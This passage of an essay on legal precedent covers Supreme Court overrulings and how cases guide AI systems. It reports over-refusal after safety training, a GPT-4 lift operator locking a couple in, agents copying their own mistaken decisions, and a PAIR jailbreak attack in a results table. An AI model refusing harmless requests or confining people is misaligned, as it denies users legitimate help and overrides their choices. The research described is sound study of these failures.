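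The later history of the wartime cases supports her. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit concluded that DeWitt's original report would probably have affected the Supreme Court's reasoning. It could reach that conclusion because the justices had written their reasoning down. If the Court had written only "affirmed", Hirabayashi's lawyers could still have proved that the government hid the report, but would have had much more trouble showing that the report mattered.

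Her complaint fits some other orders better than the one in *J.G.G.*, where the majority explained in a few pages that the detainees should have filed habeas petitions in the district where the government was holding them. Two months later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, the Court let the government resume deporting people to countries other than their own and gave no reasons. Three justices dissented at length. They had to guess which arguments had persuaded the majority, and so will any future court that wants to know where the majority went wrong.

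The best argument for leaving emergency orders unexplained is that they are temporary and judges have to issue them quickly. Justice Kavanaugh argued in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024) that a written opinion at such an early stage can have a "lock-in effect", because lower courts will treat hasty reasoning as settled law. *Korematsu*'s reliance on *Hirabayashi* shows that this danger is real. In 1956 the Court also used an unexplained order to correct a mistake, when it affirmed the ruling against Montgomery's segregated buses.

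A mistaken ruling issued without reasons can still become entrenched if lower courts have to follow its result. In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts that its interim orders should inform how they handle similar cases. A judge who receives an unexplained order cannot tell which facts it depended on, so she has no sound way to decide whether to distinguish her own case.

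## How often and how soon wrong rulings are corrected

The US Supreme Court seldom overrules itself openly. According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, 236 of the 29,202 rulings the Court had made by the end of its 2024 term, or about 0.8%, overturned an earlier one. Those 236 rulings overturned 292 decisions, because some overturned several at once. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and 71 of them had lasted a decade or less.

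| Years the decision stood | Number overturned | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 167 | 57% | Flag salutes (3), *Bowers* (17) |
| 25–49 | 78 | 27% | *Chevron* (40), *Roe* (49) |
| 50–74 | 19 | 7% | *Plessy* (58, counting to *Brown*), *Korematsu* (74, if 2018 counts) |
| 75–99 | 18 | 6% | *Humphrey's* (91, overruled after the count ended) |
| 100 or more | 10 | 3% | |

*Plessy* and *Korematsu* lasted longer than about five in six of the decisions the Court eventually overturned. The Court decided *Plessy* at a time when it rarely overturned precedents. Only six rulings did so in the twenty terms from 1885 to 1904, compared with 30 from 1945 to 1964.

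These figures come from the Library of Congress, which keeps the official list of overruled decisions in the Constitution Annotated, a commentary on the Constitution. The list depends partly on judgement. GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) explains that some overrulings "must be deduced" from related cases, and that people can disagree about them. For example, the library counts *Korematsu* as overruled although the Court never formally overturned it, according to the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*.

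### What predicts an overruling

Most early studies examined only decisions that the Supreme Court had overruled. This method cannot identify what makes overruling likely, because the precedents that survived may have had the same features. *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Spriggs and Hansford, 2001) avoided this problem by following 5,971 cases, nearly everything the Court decided after oral argument from its 1946 term to its 1995 term. The Court overruled 97 of them during those years. For each year, the study estimated the risk that the Court would overrule a precedent that had survived until then.

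For an average precedent in its 25th year, the risk was about 0.036%, or one in 2,800. Several features changed it:

| Feature of the precedent | Effect on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Each later majority opinion that distinguished, limited, questioned or criticised it | +57.4% |
| A majority of only one vote | +53.6% |
| Each concurring opinion | +22.4% |
| Each point of ideological distance from the current Court | +4.4% |
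| A unanimous vote | −46.9% |
| Interpreting a statute instead of the Constitution | −48.2% |

A precedent gained no statistically significant protection when later majorities followed it. The views of Congress and the president made no clear difference either.

Because the percentages compound, ten negative treatments multiply the yearly risk by 1.574¹⁰ ≈ 93, while the largest ideological distance in the data, about 56 points, multiplies it by 1.044⁵⁶ ≈ 11. Spriggs and Hansford illustrated the difference with a constitutional precedent decided by one vote. It would have a 78% chance of surviving beyond 50 years if the Court drifted steadily away from it in ideology, but only a 20% chance if the Court treated it negatively every five years. An average precedent would have a 97% chance.

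They concluded that legal norms influence overruling more than the justices' policy preferences do. But justices who dislike a precedent often narrow it before they overrule it, so negative treatment may itself reflect ideology. *Humphrey's Executor* seems to have followed this pattern. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts that during Trump's first term the Court let him dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency and described *Humphrey's* as covering only multimember agencies without substantial executive power. Six years later much the same majority overruled it. The study measures ideology separately, but only roughly, by the percentage of liberal votes in each justice's career.

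*Korematsu* is too old to be in the data, but the result helps explain why it survived. The government issued no more exclusion orders, so later majorities had little occasion to distinguish or limit the ruling.

### Overruling without saying so

In May 2025 Chief Justice Roberts told an audience at Georgetown University that people misunderstood how often his Court overruled precedents. He said it averaged fewer than two a year, a lower rate than any of its modern predecessors, according to Fritze's *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it's not*. The official count supports him. Pew found 21 rulings that overturned precedents in the 2005 to 2024 terms, compared with 69 from 1965 to 1984. But the Court decided less than half as many cases in the later period, so the share of its rulings that overturned a precedent fell only from 2.1% to 1.4%.

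Critics answer that the Court can strip a precedent of its force without overruling it. Ten days after Roberts spoke, the justices let Trump's dismissal of two labour officials stand, although *Humphrey's* was still in force. Fritze also cites the political scientist Lee Epstein, who studied 558 cases from 2005 to 2013 in which lawyers had attacked a precedent. Epstein found that the Court explicitly overturned the precedent in 4% of these cases but departed from it in about 28%. Even the count of explicit overrulings depends heavily on definitions, since 4% of 558 is about 22 cases in nine years, while Pew found 21 in twenty terms.

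A precedent's lifespan is also hard to measure when a court abandons it without saying so. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Court adopted a test for whether a government has unconstitutionally promoted religion. In 2022 Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Court had "long ago" abandoned the test. As *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* points out, he didn't explain exactly when or how, and the dissenters thought the Court was only then overruling it.

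The sharpest recent dispute is over *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in April 2026. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids election rules that result in voters of one race having less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. Congress adopted that wording in 1982, after the Court had required proof of intentional discrimination. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Court required minority voters challenging an electoral map to show that they could form a majority in a reasonably compact district, that they voted together, and that white voters usually voted as a bloc to defeat their candidates. If they showed all three, judges then considered all the circumstances. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Court refused to revise this test and applied it to Alabama's map.

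Louisiana drew a second majority-Black district after a judge found that its earlier map probably violated Section 2. Another group of voters challenged the new map, and six justices held it unconstitutional because Section 2 had not required the second district. Justice Alito wrote that the Court needed only to "update" the *Gingles* test. Challengers must now produce an alternative map without using race, and it must achieve all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones, equally well. They must also show that party loyalty does not explain why Black and white residents vote differently.

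Alito wrote, "We have not overruled Allen." He reasoned that the Court decides cases on the arguments the litigants make, and that Alabama had not defended its map as a way to help a political party, whereas Louisiana openly wanted to protect Republican incumbents. He also accused the dissenters of respecting only the precedents they liked, because they criticised the Court's 2019 ruling that federal judges cannot hear challenges to partisan maps.

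Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the "updates" would destroy the law. She argued that the new test would let a state split a compact Black community among six mostly white districts if it claimed a partisan aim. *Allen* had relied on the strong presumption against overruling the Court's readings of statutes, but the majority in *Callais* never mentioned that presumption. Kagan thought nothing had changed in the three years between the two rulings.

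The reason model of precedent partly supports Alito. A partisan aim is a factor in the state's favour that was missing from *Allen*, so the Court was free to rule the other way. But it did more than distinguish *Allen*, because its new requirements apply to every such challenge. Where race and party largely coincide, a state can now defend its map by announcing a partisan goal, and Alabama could do this as easily as Louisiana. Kagan therefore describes the effect of *Callais* better, even if *Allen* technically survives. After *Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court cancelled a lower-court ruling in the Alabama litigation. A dissenting justice objected that the lower court had separately found intentional discrimination, a finding that *Callais* did not affect.

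Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, told Fritze that the label matters because it is harder to argue that Congress or anyone else should respond when only lawyers can tell what is left of a precedent. This concern is especially strong for a statute that Congress has already rewritten once to reverse the Court. Even if the opinion were clearer, a new statute might fail too, because Alito also reasoned that a broader reading of Section 2 would exceed Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans racial discrimination in voting.

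Leaving a precedent formally in place can also help correct a mistake. Narrowing *Plessy* in *Sweatt* and *McLaurin* let the justices act unanimously and in steps, although a year later the judges in *Briggs* could still treat *Plessy* as the leading case on schools. Amar (2007) argued in *The Supreme Court's Problematic Use of Precedent Over the Past Term* that openly overruling a decision is sometimes better than interpreting it selectively.

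### Three years and seventeen years

An open correction can come quickly, as it did in the flag-salute cases. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Court let a Pennsylvania school district expel two Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to salute the flag. It overruled that decision in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), after three justices had changed their minds and two new ones had joined. The Witnesses also had an organisation with lawyers willing to keep suing. Nobody had much to lose from the change, since schools could easily stop punishing children.

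The justices' public change of mind also affected the lower court in *Barnette*, where Judge John Parker declined to follow *Gobitis* because so many sitting justices had by then rejected it. Nine years later, in *Briggs v. Elliott*, he had no such clear signal about *Plessy* and followed it.

*Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) lasted longer. The Court voted five to four to uphold a Georgia sodomy law under which police had arrested a gay man in his own bedroom. States rarely prosecuted adults for private sex, so lawyers had few criminal cases in which to challenge the ruling. Such laws still affected gay people in disputes over jobs and children. In 1998 police arrested two men in a Houston apartment, and Lambda Legal, a gay rights organisation, defended them.

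While *Lawrence v. Texas* was pending, Amar and Amar (2002) asked whether the Court should reaffirm *Bowers*, since *Casey* had called for special reasons to overrule a precedent, beyond its being wrong. In 2003, five justices overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that *Bowers* had been wrong when the Court decided it, and that nobody had relied on it in a way that justified keeping it. Only three of the justices who decided *Bowers* in 1986 were still on the Court.

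New judges helped in both cases, but they are not enough on their own. By 1927 every justice who had decided *Plessy* had left the Court, and their successors unanimously extended the "separate but equal" doctrine in *Gong Lum*. Low reliance is not enough either, since little depended on *Korematsu* and it was still not among the first mistakes to be corrected. In the two faster corrections, a live dispute reached judges who were willing to change the law, and an organisation was ready to litigate it. *Plessy*'s opponents had plenty of disputes, but they needed decades to build an organised challenge and find a Court that would accept it. By then whole school systems depended on the ruling.

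### Rulings that remain in form

Some widely condemned decisions have outlasted *Plessy* because the Court has never formally overruled them.

In the Insular Cases, which began in 1901, the Court held that the Constitution does not fully apply in territories such as Puerto Rico. Justice Gorsuch wrote in 2022 that these rulings rest on racial stereotypes and deserve no place in the law. Later that year the Court declined to hear a case in which people from American Samoa asked it to overrule the Insular Cases. American Samoa's own government opposed the challenge, partly because it feared that the challenge would threaten local rules that keep land in Samoan ownership. Even people whom a ruling treats as less than equal can therefore disagree about overruling it, because some have come to rely on it.

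*Buck v. Bell* (1927) upheld Virginia's forced sterilisation of Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". In 1942 the Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising certain repeat offenders, but on the narrower ground that it treated similar criminals differently. Virginia repealed its own law in 1974. Like *Korematsu*, *Buck* was left standing mainly because governments largely abandoned the practice it had allowed.

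The Chinese Exclusion Case (1889) survives for the opposite reason, which is that the government still uses the power it recognised every day. The Court upheld a law that stopped a Chinese labourer from returning to his home in California, and recognised a sweeping federal power to exclude foreigners. Congress repealed the exclusion laws in 1943, but the power remained. The Court cited the case in 1972 when it allowed officials to refuse a visa to a Marxist scholar, and it relied partly on that 1972 ruling in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the same opinion that condemned *Korematsu*.

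Slavery-era precedents survive in ordinary private law. The Citing Slavery Project, led by the legal historian Justin Simard, documents modern citations of cases about enslaved people. Many of these cases were disputes over sales, debts or inheritances in which courts treated the people as property. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery but left in place the general rules of contract and evidence that judges had stated in those cases. Courts can still find these rules useful, much as they kept *Korematsu*'s sentence about rigid scrutiny. If a judge cites one of these cases without mentioning its origin, readers won't know to ask whether slavery shaped the rule.

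### Mistakes outside the count

Nobody knows how many mistakes the Court has made, so none of these figures measures how well it corrects them. If 5% of its 29,202 rulings were wrong, that would be about 1,460 mistakes, and its 292 overrulings would have corrected at most 20% of them. If 20% were wrong, the overrulings would have corrected at most 5%. The actual shares would be lower if some of the overturned decisions were right.

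The average lifespan of 29 years is also misleading because it covers only decisions that the Court eventually overturned. *Buck* has stood for 99 years and is not included. If the Court overruled it tomorrow, the average would rise, even though the Court would have become better at correcting itself.

People recognise *Buck* as a mistake, so they can at least argue about it. A list of mistaken rulings leaves out any that judges and lawyers still accept, so readers cannot use it to tell those rulings from correct ones. In 1927, a list of errors drawn up by the justices would have omitted *Plessy*, which all nine had just treated as settled law.

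## How past cases are used to guide AI systems

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. Developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People now also use language models to make decisions, such as whether a website should remove a comment.

Developers usually write rules for how a model should behave. Some also add cases, each with a recorded outcome, because the same rule can support different answers.

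### How readings of one rule diverge

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Later, when the researchers told it that time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm. The same law could support either decision.

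The researchers then measured how often models disagree about a rule. They adapted 56 rules that the AI company Anthropic had written for its Claude models, and asked five openly available models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%.

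These figures look worse than they are, because one dissenting model out of five counts as disagreement. If each model independently departed from a common answer 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about 50% of conversations (0.87⁵). But for disagreement to reach 85%, each would have to depart from it about 32% of the time, which is a lot for a yes-or-no question.

The wording of the rules probably added to the disagreement. Anthropic wrote them for choosing the better of two responses, but He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements. One says that a response must encourage "a sense of brotherhood". A soup recipe neither obeys nor breaks that rule, so the models may often have differed over whether it applied at all.

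The researchers reduced disagreement without cases by telling the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly. But a model also has to interpret that instruction, whereas a decided case gives an answer for at least one set of facts.

### Worked examples in published documents

The simplest form of case-based guidance is a worked example in a document that describes how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most examples pair a short request with one response that follows the Spec and one that does not. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The response that follows the Spec provides the plan, and the other first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

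OpenAI's staff decide these cases. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. Staff keep the number of examples fairly small and choose hard requests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The examples are closer to the hypothetical disputes in a law textbook than to precedents, since staff write both the facts and the answer.

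OpenAI compares its approach to a written constitution and case law. A constitution cannot anticipate every situation, so a government also needs explicit rulings. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to fill both roles. This makes a wrong example much easier to correct than a wrong precedent, because the people who approve the rules also approve the examples and can delete an example without waiting for a lawsuit.

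OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. According to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18 version removed outdated guidance written for older models. The current version, dated October 29, 2026, was announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It groups the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and drops most of the detailed advice on style.

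The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer. If he is right, those examples add little, because a reader could have worked out the answers from the rules. An example is most useful when two principles conflict and the recorded outcome shows which one should prevail.

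Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to relying on rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it does impose. Anthropic's staff wrote the current version, dated January 2026, with contributions from several Claude models. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that the constitution includes multiple examples of choices Claude might face.

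Anthropic also warns that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when this did not serve the person, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting people's needs. A badly chosen example could presumably also affect a model's behaviour well beyond the situation it described.

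Anthropic expects to revise the constitution, and writes that parts of its current thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". Courts rarely say this about a ruling when they issue it. Revising the constitution, however, does not immediately change a model. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to create training data and rank responses. The document therefore also shapes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, which do not change until someone trains the model again. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that training can lag behind changes to the Model Spec.

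### Repositories of judged cases

A developer can also keep cases in a separate collection. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build one and tried its early steps on requests for legal advice. They began with 33 questions, many of them from an online forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who sold users' data and wanted a legal strategy.

In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts would affect how an AI system should answer. For the game company, these facts included whether any users were children and whether advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question by varying one such fact at a time. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected data separately, and in a third they shared their data with the company.

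Members of the public would decide the cases. Each person would see a question with five kinds of response, including a refusal, general advice and a detailed answer, and rate how appropriate and how harmful each response was. The repository would store these ratings with the question.

The facts that the experts identify work much like the factors in Horty's model of precedent, because both determine which differences between cases matter. If the experts overlook a relevant fact, GPT-4 will vary it only by chance, and the public may never be asked to consider it. A repository has an advantage over training because people can inspect it, edit it and use it with a different model. But Feng and colleagues proposed the process without testing whether it improved a model's answers.

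### Looking up past decisions

Two of the same researchers later tested a system that looks up past decisions whenever it makes a new one. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Suppose someone in an online gaming community posts an invitation to a chat group, and the system has to decide whether to remove it.

1. The system converts the comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the 15 past comments whose numbers are closest.
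2. A language model considers each past comment in turn, together with its recorded outcome, and answers yes or no to whether it is a good precedent for the new one.
3. The system derives its decision from the outcomes of the cases the model accepted. If the community had removed all of those comments, it removes the invitation too.

The model can distinguish a past case by answering no, but it cannot overrule one. In this respect it is like a lower-court judge.

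Chen and Zhang compared this method with written guidelines in five groups. Three were Reddit communities, whose decisions to keep or remove comments served as the correct answers. The other two were made up of people who had seen toxic material online, either as targets or only as observers, and their ratings of how toxic posts were served as the correct answers. In four of the five groups, a language model matched the group's decisions more often when it used cases than when it used guidelines, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points. When people followed the same process, the gain in those groups was 16.0 to 23.3 points.

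The exception was AmItheAsshole, a community where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. Cases made no significant difference there, for people or for the model. The researchers suspect this is because its moderators tolerated ambiguous comments anyway.

They also tested whether past cases helped only when they were binding. After marking which cases applied, the human participants gave their own decision, which did not have to follow those cases. In the four groups where binding cases had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on the guidelines. So in those groups, people did better only when the cases they accepted settled the result, and seeing relevant examples was not enough. In AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points. The researchers did not test free decisions by the language model because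 the cases would not all fit into a single prompt.

This result resembles the argument that precedent restrains judges. People who could set the cases aside probably relied more on their own views, which often differed from the community's. That is a good reason to bind them to the cases if the aim is to reproduce what the community does, but not if the community was wrong.

### Training a model on cases

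A developer can also train a model on cases instead of having it look them up. OpenAI had already trained some models to reason through detailed safety rules before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether cases could replace most of those rules. Their example is a teacher who wants an exercise in which students attack a simple website they host themselves. A model that followed a rule against writing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help. It could learn from a case that the answer depends on who owns the target and whether the code would work against real systems.

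The researchers compared detailed rules with a short set of rules accompanied by cases. They put each version in the prompt, and also trained models on 500 harmful requests with reasoning and answers based on each version. The table shows how much useful detail two models gave in answer to harmful requests under an attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request until it succeeds. Lower scores are safer.

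| Guidance | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.4 | 69.3 |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| Short rules and cases in the prompt | 58.2 | 38.5 |
| Training to refuse, without reasoning | 32.0 | 43.1 |
| Training on detailed rules | 33.9 | 67.5 |
| Training on short rules and cases | 27.5 | 66.0 |

Short rules with cases always did better than detailed rules, but sometimes only slightly. With LLaMA, adding either kind of guidance to the prompt made the attack more successful than adding nothing. With Deepthought, training on cases hardly helped against this attack, and simply training the model to refuse worked much better.

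Training a model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse harmless ones. The researchers tested this with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. Detailed rules in the prompt made every model they tested less helpful on such questions. Training on cases also reduced helpfulness, but by less than training on detailed rules. The researchers then developed Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment, which rewards a model for reasoning well about cases it generates itself. They report that this method made models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, while preserving their general abilities.

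In these comparisons, the versions with cases also had much shorter rules, so some of the improvement may have come from removing the long rules. Jin and colleagues think the long rules made models focus too much on the listed dangers and miss others.

After training, the cases influence the model through its parameters, so nobody can simply find one and delete it. Other models also help decide the cases. GPT-4o sorted the original requests into categories of harm and filtered out poor reasoning and responses. The final method treats every request in its training set as one the model should refuse, so if a harmless request got in by mistake, training would reward the model for refusing it.

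### An agent's record of its own work

An AI agent uses a model to carry out tasks over many steps, often with access to files or other software. It can keep a record of past tasks and consult that record when a similar task comes up. The idea is much older than language models. Feng and colleagues trace it to research on case-based reasoning, in which a system retrieves a similar case, adapts its solution to the new problem and stores the result.

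When an agent retains its results, its own decisions become its precedents. Suppose a refund agent approves a request made after the deadline and records the task as completed. When the next late request arrives, the agent finds this record, approves the request and stores that decision too. Its memory now contains two cases in favour of late refunds, but the second adds no independent evidence, much like the later rulings in an information cascade. Unless somebody checks the record, only the agent has judged either case.

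Developers also let models remember what users tell them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October version of the Model Spec includes new guidance on context and memory. In one example, a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account their earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets them correct it. An agent could likewise show which of its own past decisions it was relying on.

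### Agreeing on an answer without agreeing on why

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that judges and AI models face much the same problem because both must apply general language and past examples to situations nobody foresaw. He compares rule-based guidance to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law through its underlying principles, and case-based guidance to Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

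Sunstein describes what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept the same outcome for different reasons. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to secretly read his wife's messages. One person thinks the chatbot should refuse because the wife has a right to privacy, another because spying on her may be illegal, and a third because it could lead to violence. They might argue for weeks about a general principle, but they can immediately record that the chatbot should refuse in this case. This is a strong argument for using cases to guide a model that serves people with very different values.

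The three people may not agree on the next case, however. If a mother asks how to read her eight-year-old's messages, their reasons may lead to different answers. The stored refusal does not settle the question either, just as the ruling on the snail in the ginger beer did not settle how many other products it covered. Judges help with this problem by publishing their reasons. Chen and Zhang deliberately left reasons out and asked only whether a past case applied, because writing a full argument for each case takes too much work.

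Caputo discloses that he began working with the University of Washington researchers behind the case-based methods after he first wrote the essay. His argument does not depend on their results, but he is not a neutral judge of them.

### The mistakes of the first deciders

All these methods can pass on the mistakes of whoever decided the first cases. Chen and Zhang explicitly assume that those decisions were right, treating past judgments as "a reliable source of truth", in keeping with stare decisis.

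Their experiment could not show what happens when that assumption is false. They used a tenth of each group's data as the store of past cases and another tenth to test the results, so the same group supplied both the precedents and the answers counted as correct. Suppose a community's moderators wrongly remove harmless comments written in a regional dialect, which make up 5% of all comments. A system that copied the moderators perfectly would score 100%, while a better system that differed only in leaving those comments up would score 95%.

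People can often find mistakes in written rules by reading them. If the community had a rule against that dialect, anyone could quote it and object. A collection of several thousand decisions could have the same effect without any single entry looking unusual, and someone would have to compare many removals to notice the pattern.

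## Experiments on wrong past cases in AI systems

Chen and Zhang assumed that the past decisions in their system were right. Other researchers have tested what happens when some past cases are wrong, both when people supply the cases and when an AI agent stores its own work.

### Changing only the recorded outcome

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases. They kept the request the same and changed either the facts or the recorded outcomes of the past cases. The requests were close calls, meaning the main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had approved each in one, two or three of four trial decisions.

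In one request, a customer of Steam, an online shop for video games, wanted a refund because an update had removed the cooperative mode that the shop advertised. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretionary review. The three past cases included the same complaint, but there was a good reason to refuse each one. One customer wanted money back for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had been banned from the game, and the third had owned it for 200 days and played for 120 hours.

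DeepSeek decided this request six times in each condition. It approved the refund once without past cases, and never when the past cases had no recorded outcome or were denials. When the researchers changed the three denials to approvals, it approved the refund all six times. It explained one of these decisions by saying the complaint was valid "as in similar past cases". The model followed the past approvals even though the policy did not support them.

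The same change greatly raised approval across the whole experiment. On 65 requests under nine public policies, approval rose by 41.7 percentage points in DeepSeek and 32.7 in GPT-5.6 Luna. On 34 requests to fictional organisations, it rose by 53.7 points in DeepSeek, 31.2 in Luna and 30.9 in Claude Haiku 5.5.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the outcomes hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. This may be a contrast effect, since three hours of play looks like a lot next to three customers who played for less than two hours. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it did not simply correct the model's errors.

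The table shows how often DeepSeek approved requests under the public policies. Without past cases it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded outcome of the three past cases | Facts deserved approval | Facts deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denial | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Wrong past cases moved decisions much more than correct ones. Replacing three correct denials with three correct approvals raised the approval rate by about 15 points, from 28.7% to 44.1%. Replacing three wrong denials with three wrong approvals raised it by 68 points. A wrongly approved case favours approval both through its outcome and because its weak facts make the new request look stronger by comparison.

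The effect of past outcomes depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the request. In those experiments each past case was a near-copy of the request, with one to five details changed. When Yao and colleagues instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect in DeepSeek fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with a margin of error that reached zero. These less similar cases had an even smaller effect, about 4 points, on requests that were mostly not close calls. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of near-copies on the fictional requests from 55.1 points to 37.5. A wrong refund decision would therefore mainly affect close calls that strongly resemble it. The researchers did not add the new decisions to the store of past cases, so they could not see whether a mistake would spread further.

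### Re-deciding cases before using them

Yao and colleagues also tested a remedy. They built a store of 468 cases with known outcomes, reversed a quarter of the outcomes at random, and retrieved the three cases closest to each of the 34 fictional requests. Before DeepSeek was given these cases, a checking model decided them again using only the policy and the facts, not the stored outcomes. Its decisions then replaced the stored ones. The researchers tried four versions, with either DeepSeek or Haiku as the checker.

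They had aimed to cut the shift caused by wrong outcomes by at least 70%, but they missed that goal. The four estimated cuts ranged from 31% to 50%, and all were too uncertain to rule out no improvement. But their measure also counted new errors that the checker introduced, which would occur even if every stored outcome were right.

An additional analysis measured only how far decisions moved in the direction of the reversed outcomes. This gave better results:

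| What DeepSeek saw | Shift with random errors | Shift with errors in the cases most likely to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outcomes | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| Stored outcomes and an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts without outcomes | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Re-decided outcomes (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

Re-deciding past cases probably removes most of the influence of wrong outcomes, although this analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight. Telling the model to rethink outcomes it could still see hardly helped when the errors were in the most relevant cases. The test favoured DeepSeek as a checker because the researchers had used DeepSeek to confirm many of the correct outcomes in the store. A checker that misreads the policy in the same way as the original decision-maker will repeat the mistake.

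### Agents that copy their own mistakes

An agent that stores its own work can create new wrong cases. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one planned short driving routes, and one identified attacks on computer networks. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, looking up similar past work for each one.

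The researchers compared four policies for adding to the memory. The figures are the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model accepted | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

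When a new task resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce output similar to the stored output, whether or not that output was right. In what Xiong and colleagues call error propagation, an agent retrieves a flawed record, copies the flaw into its current work and stores the result, which can then cause errors on a later task.

To measure the effect of errors in memory, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored routes with correct ones. At first, the agent did better with the correct routes than with its own under every storage policy. This gap grew as the agent worked if it stored every route, or every route a language model accepted. If it stored only verified routes, the gap shrank and eventually disappeared. This is good evidence that the errors in memory caused the decline, because the researchers changed the stored routes but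 kept the choice of examples the same.

The harm from storing everything varied a lot between agents. The health-record agent was wrong about five times in six with its initial memory, so most of what it stored was mistakes. For the network agent, storing everything made almost no difference.

Deleting records helped when the agent could judge them reliably, but an unreliable judge can discard good records and keep bad ones. The researchers removed records that the agent had used at least five times with poor average results. When they checked results against correct answers, this raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%. Removing rarely used records as well gave 42.9% with 248 records instead of 1,012. But when a language model judged the results, deleting records with poor results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

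The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. The researchers repeated some of them with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but only for driving, and found similar trends. They called their strict check human evaluation but simulated it by comparing the agent's work with known answers. Most deployed agents have no such answers to check against, so the 38.9% is closer to a best case than to what a company should expect.

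### Errors that return after deletion

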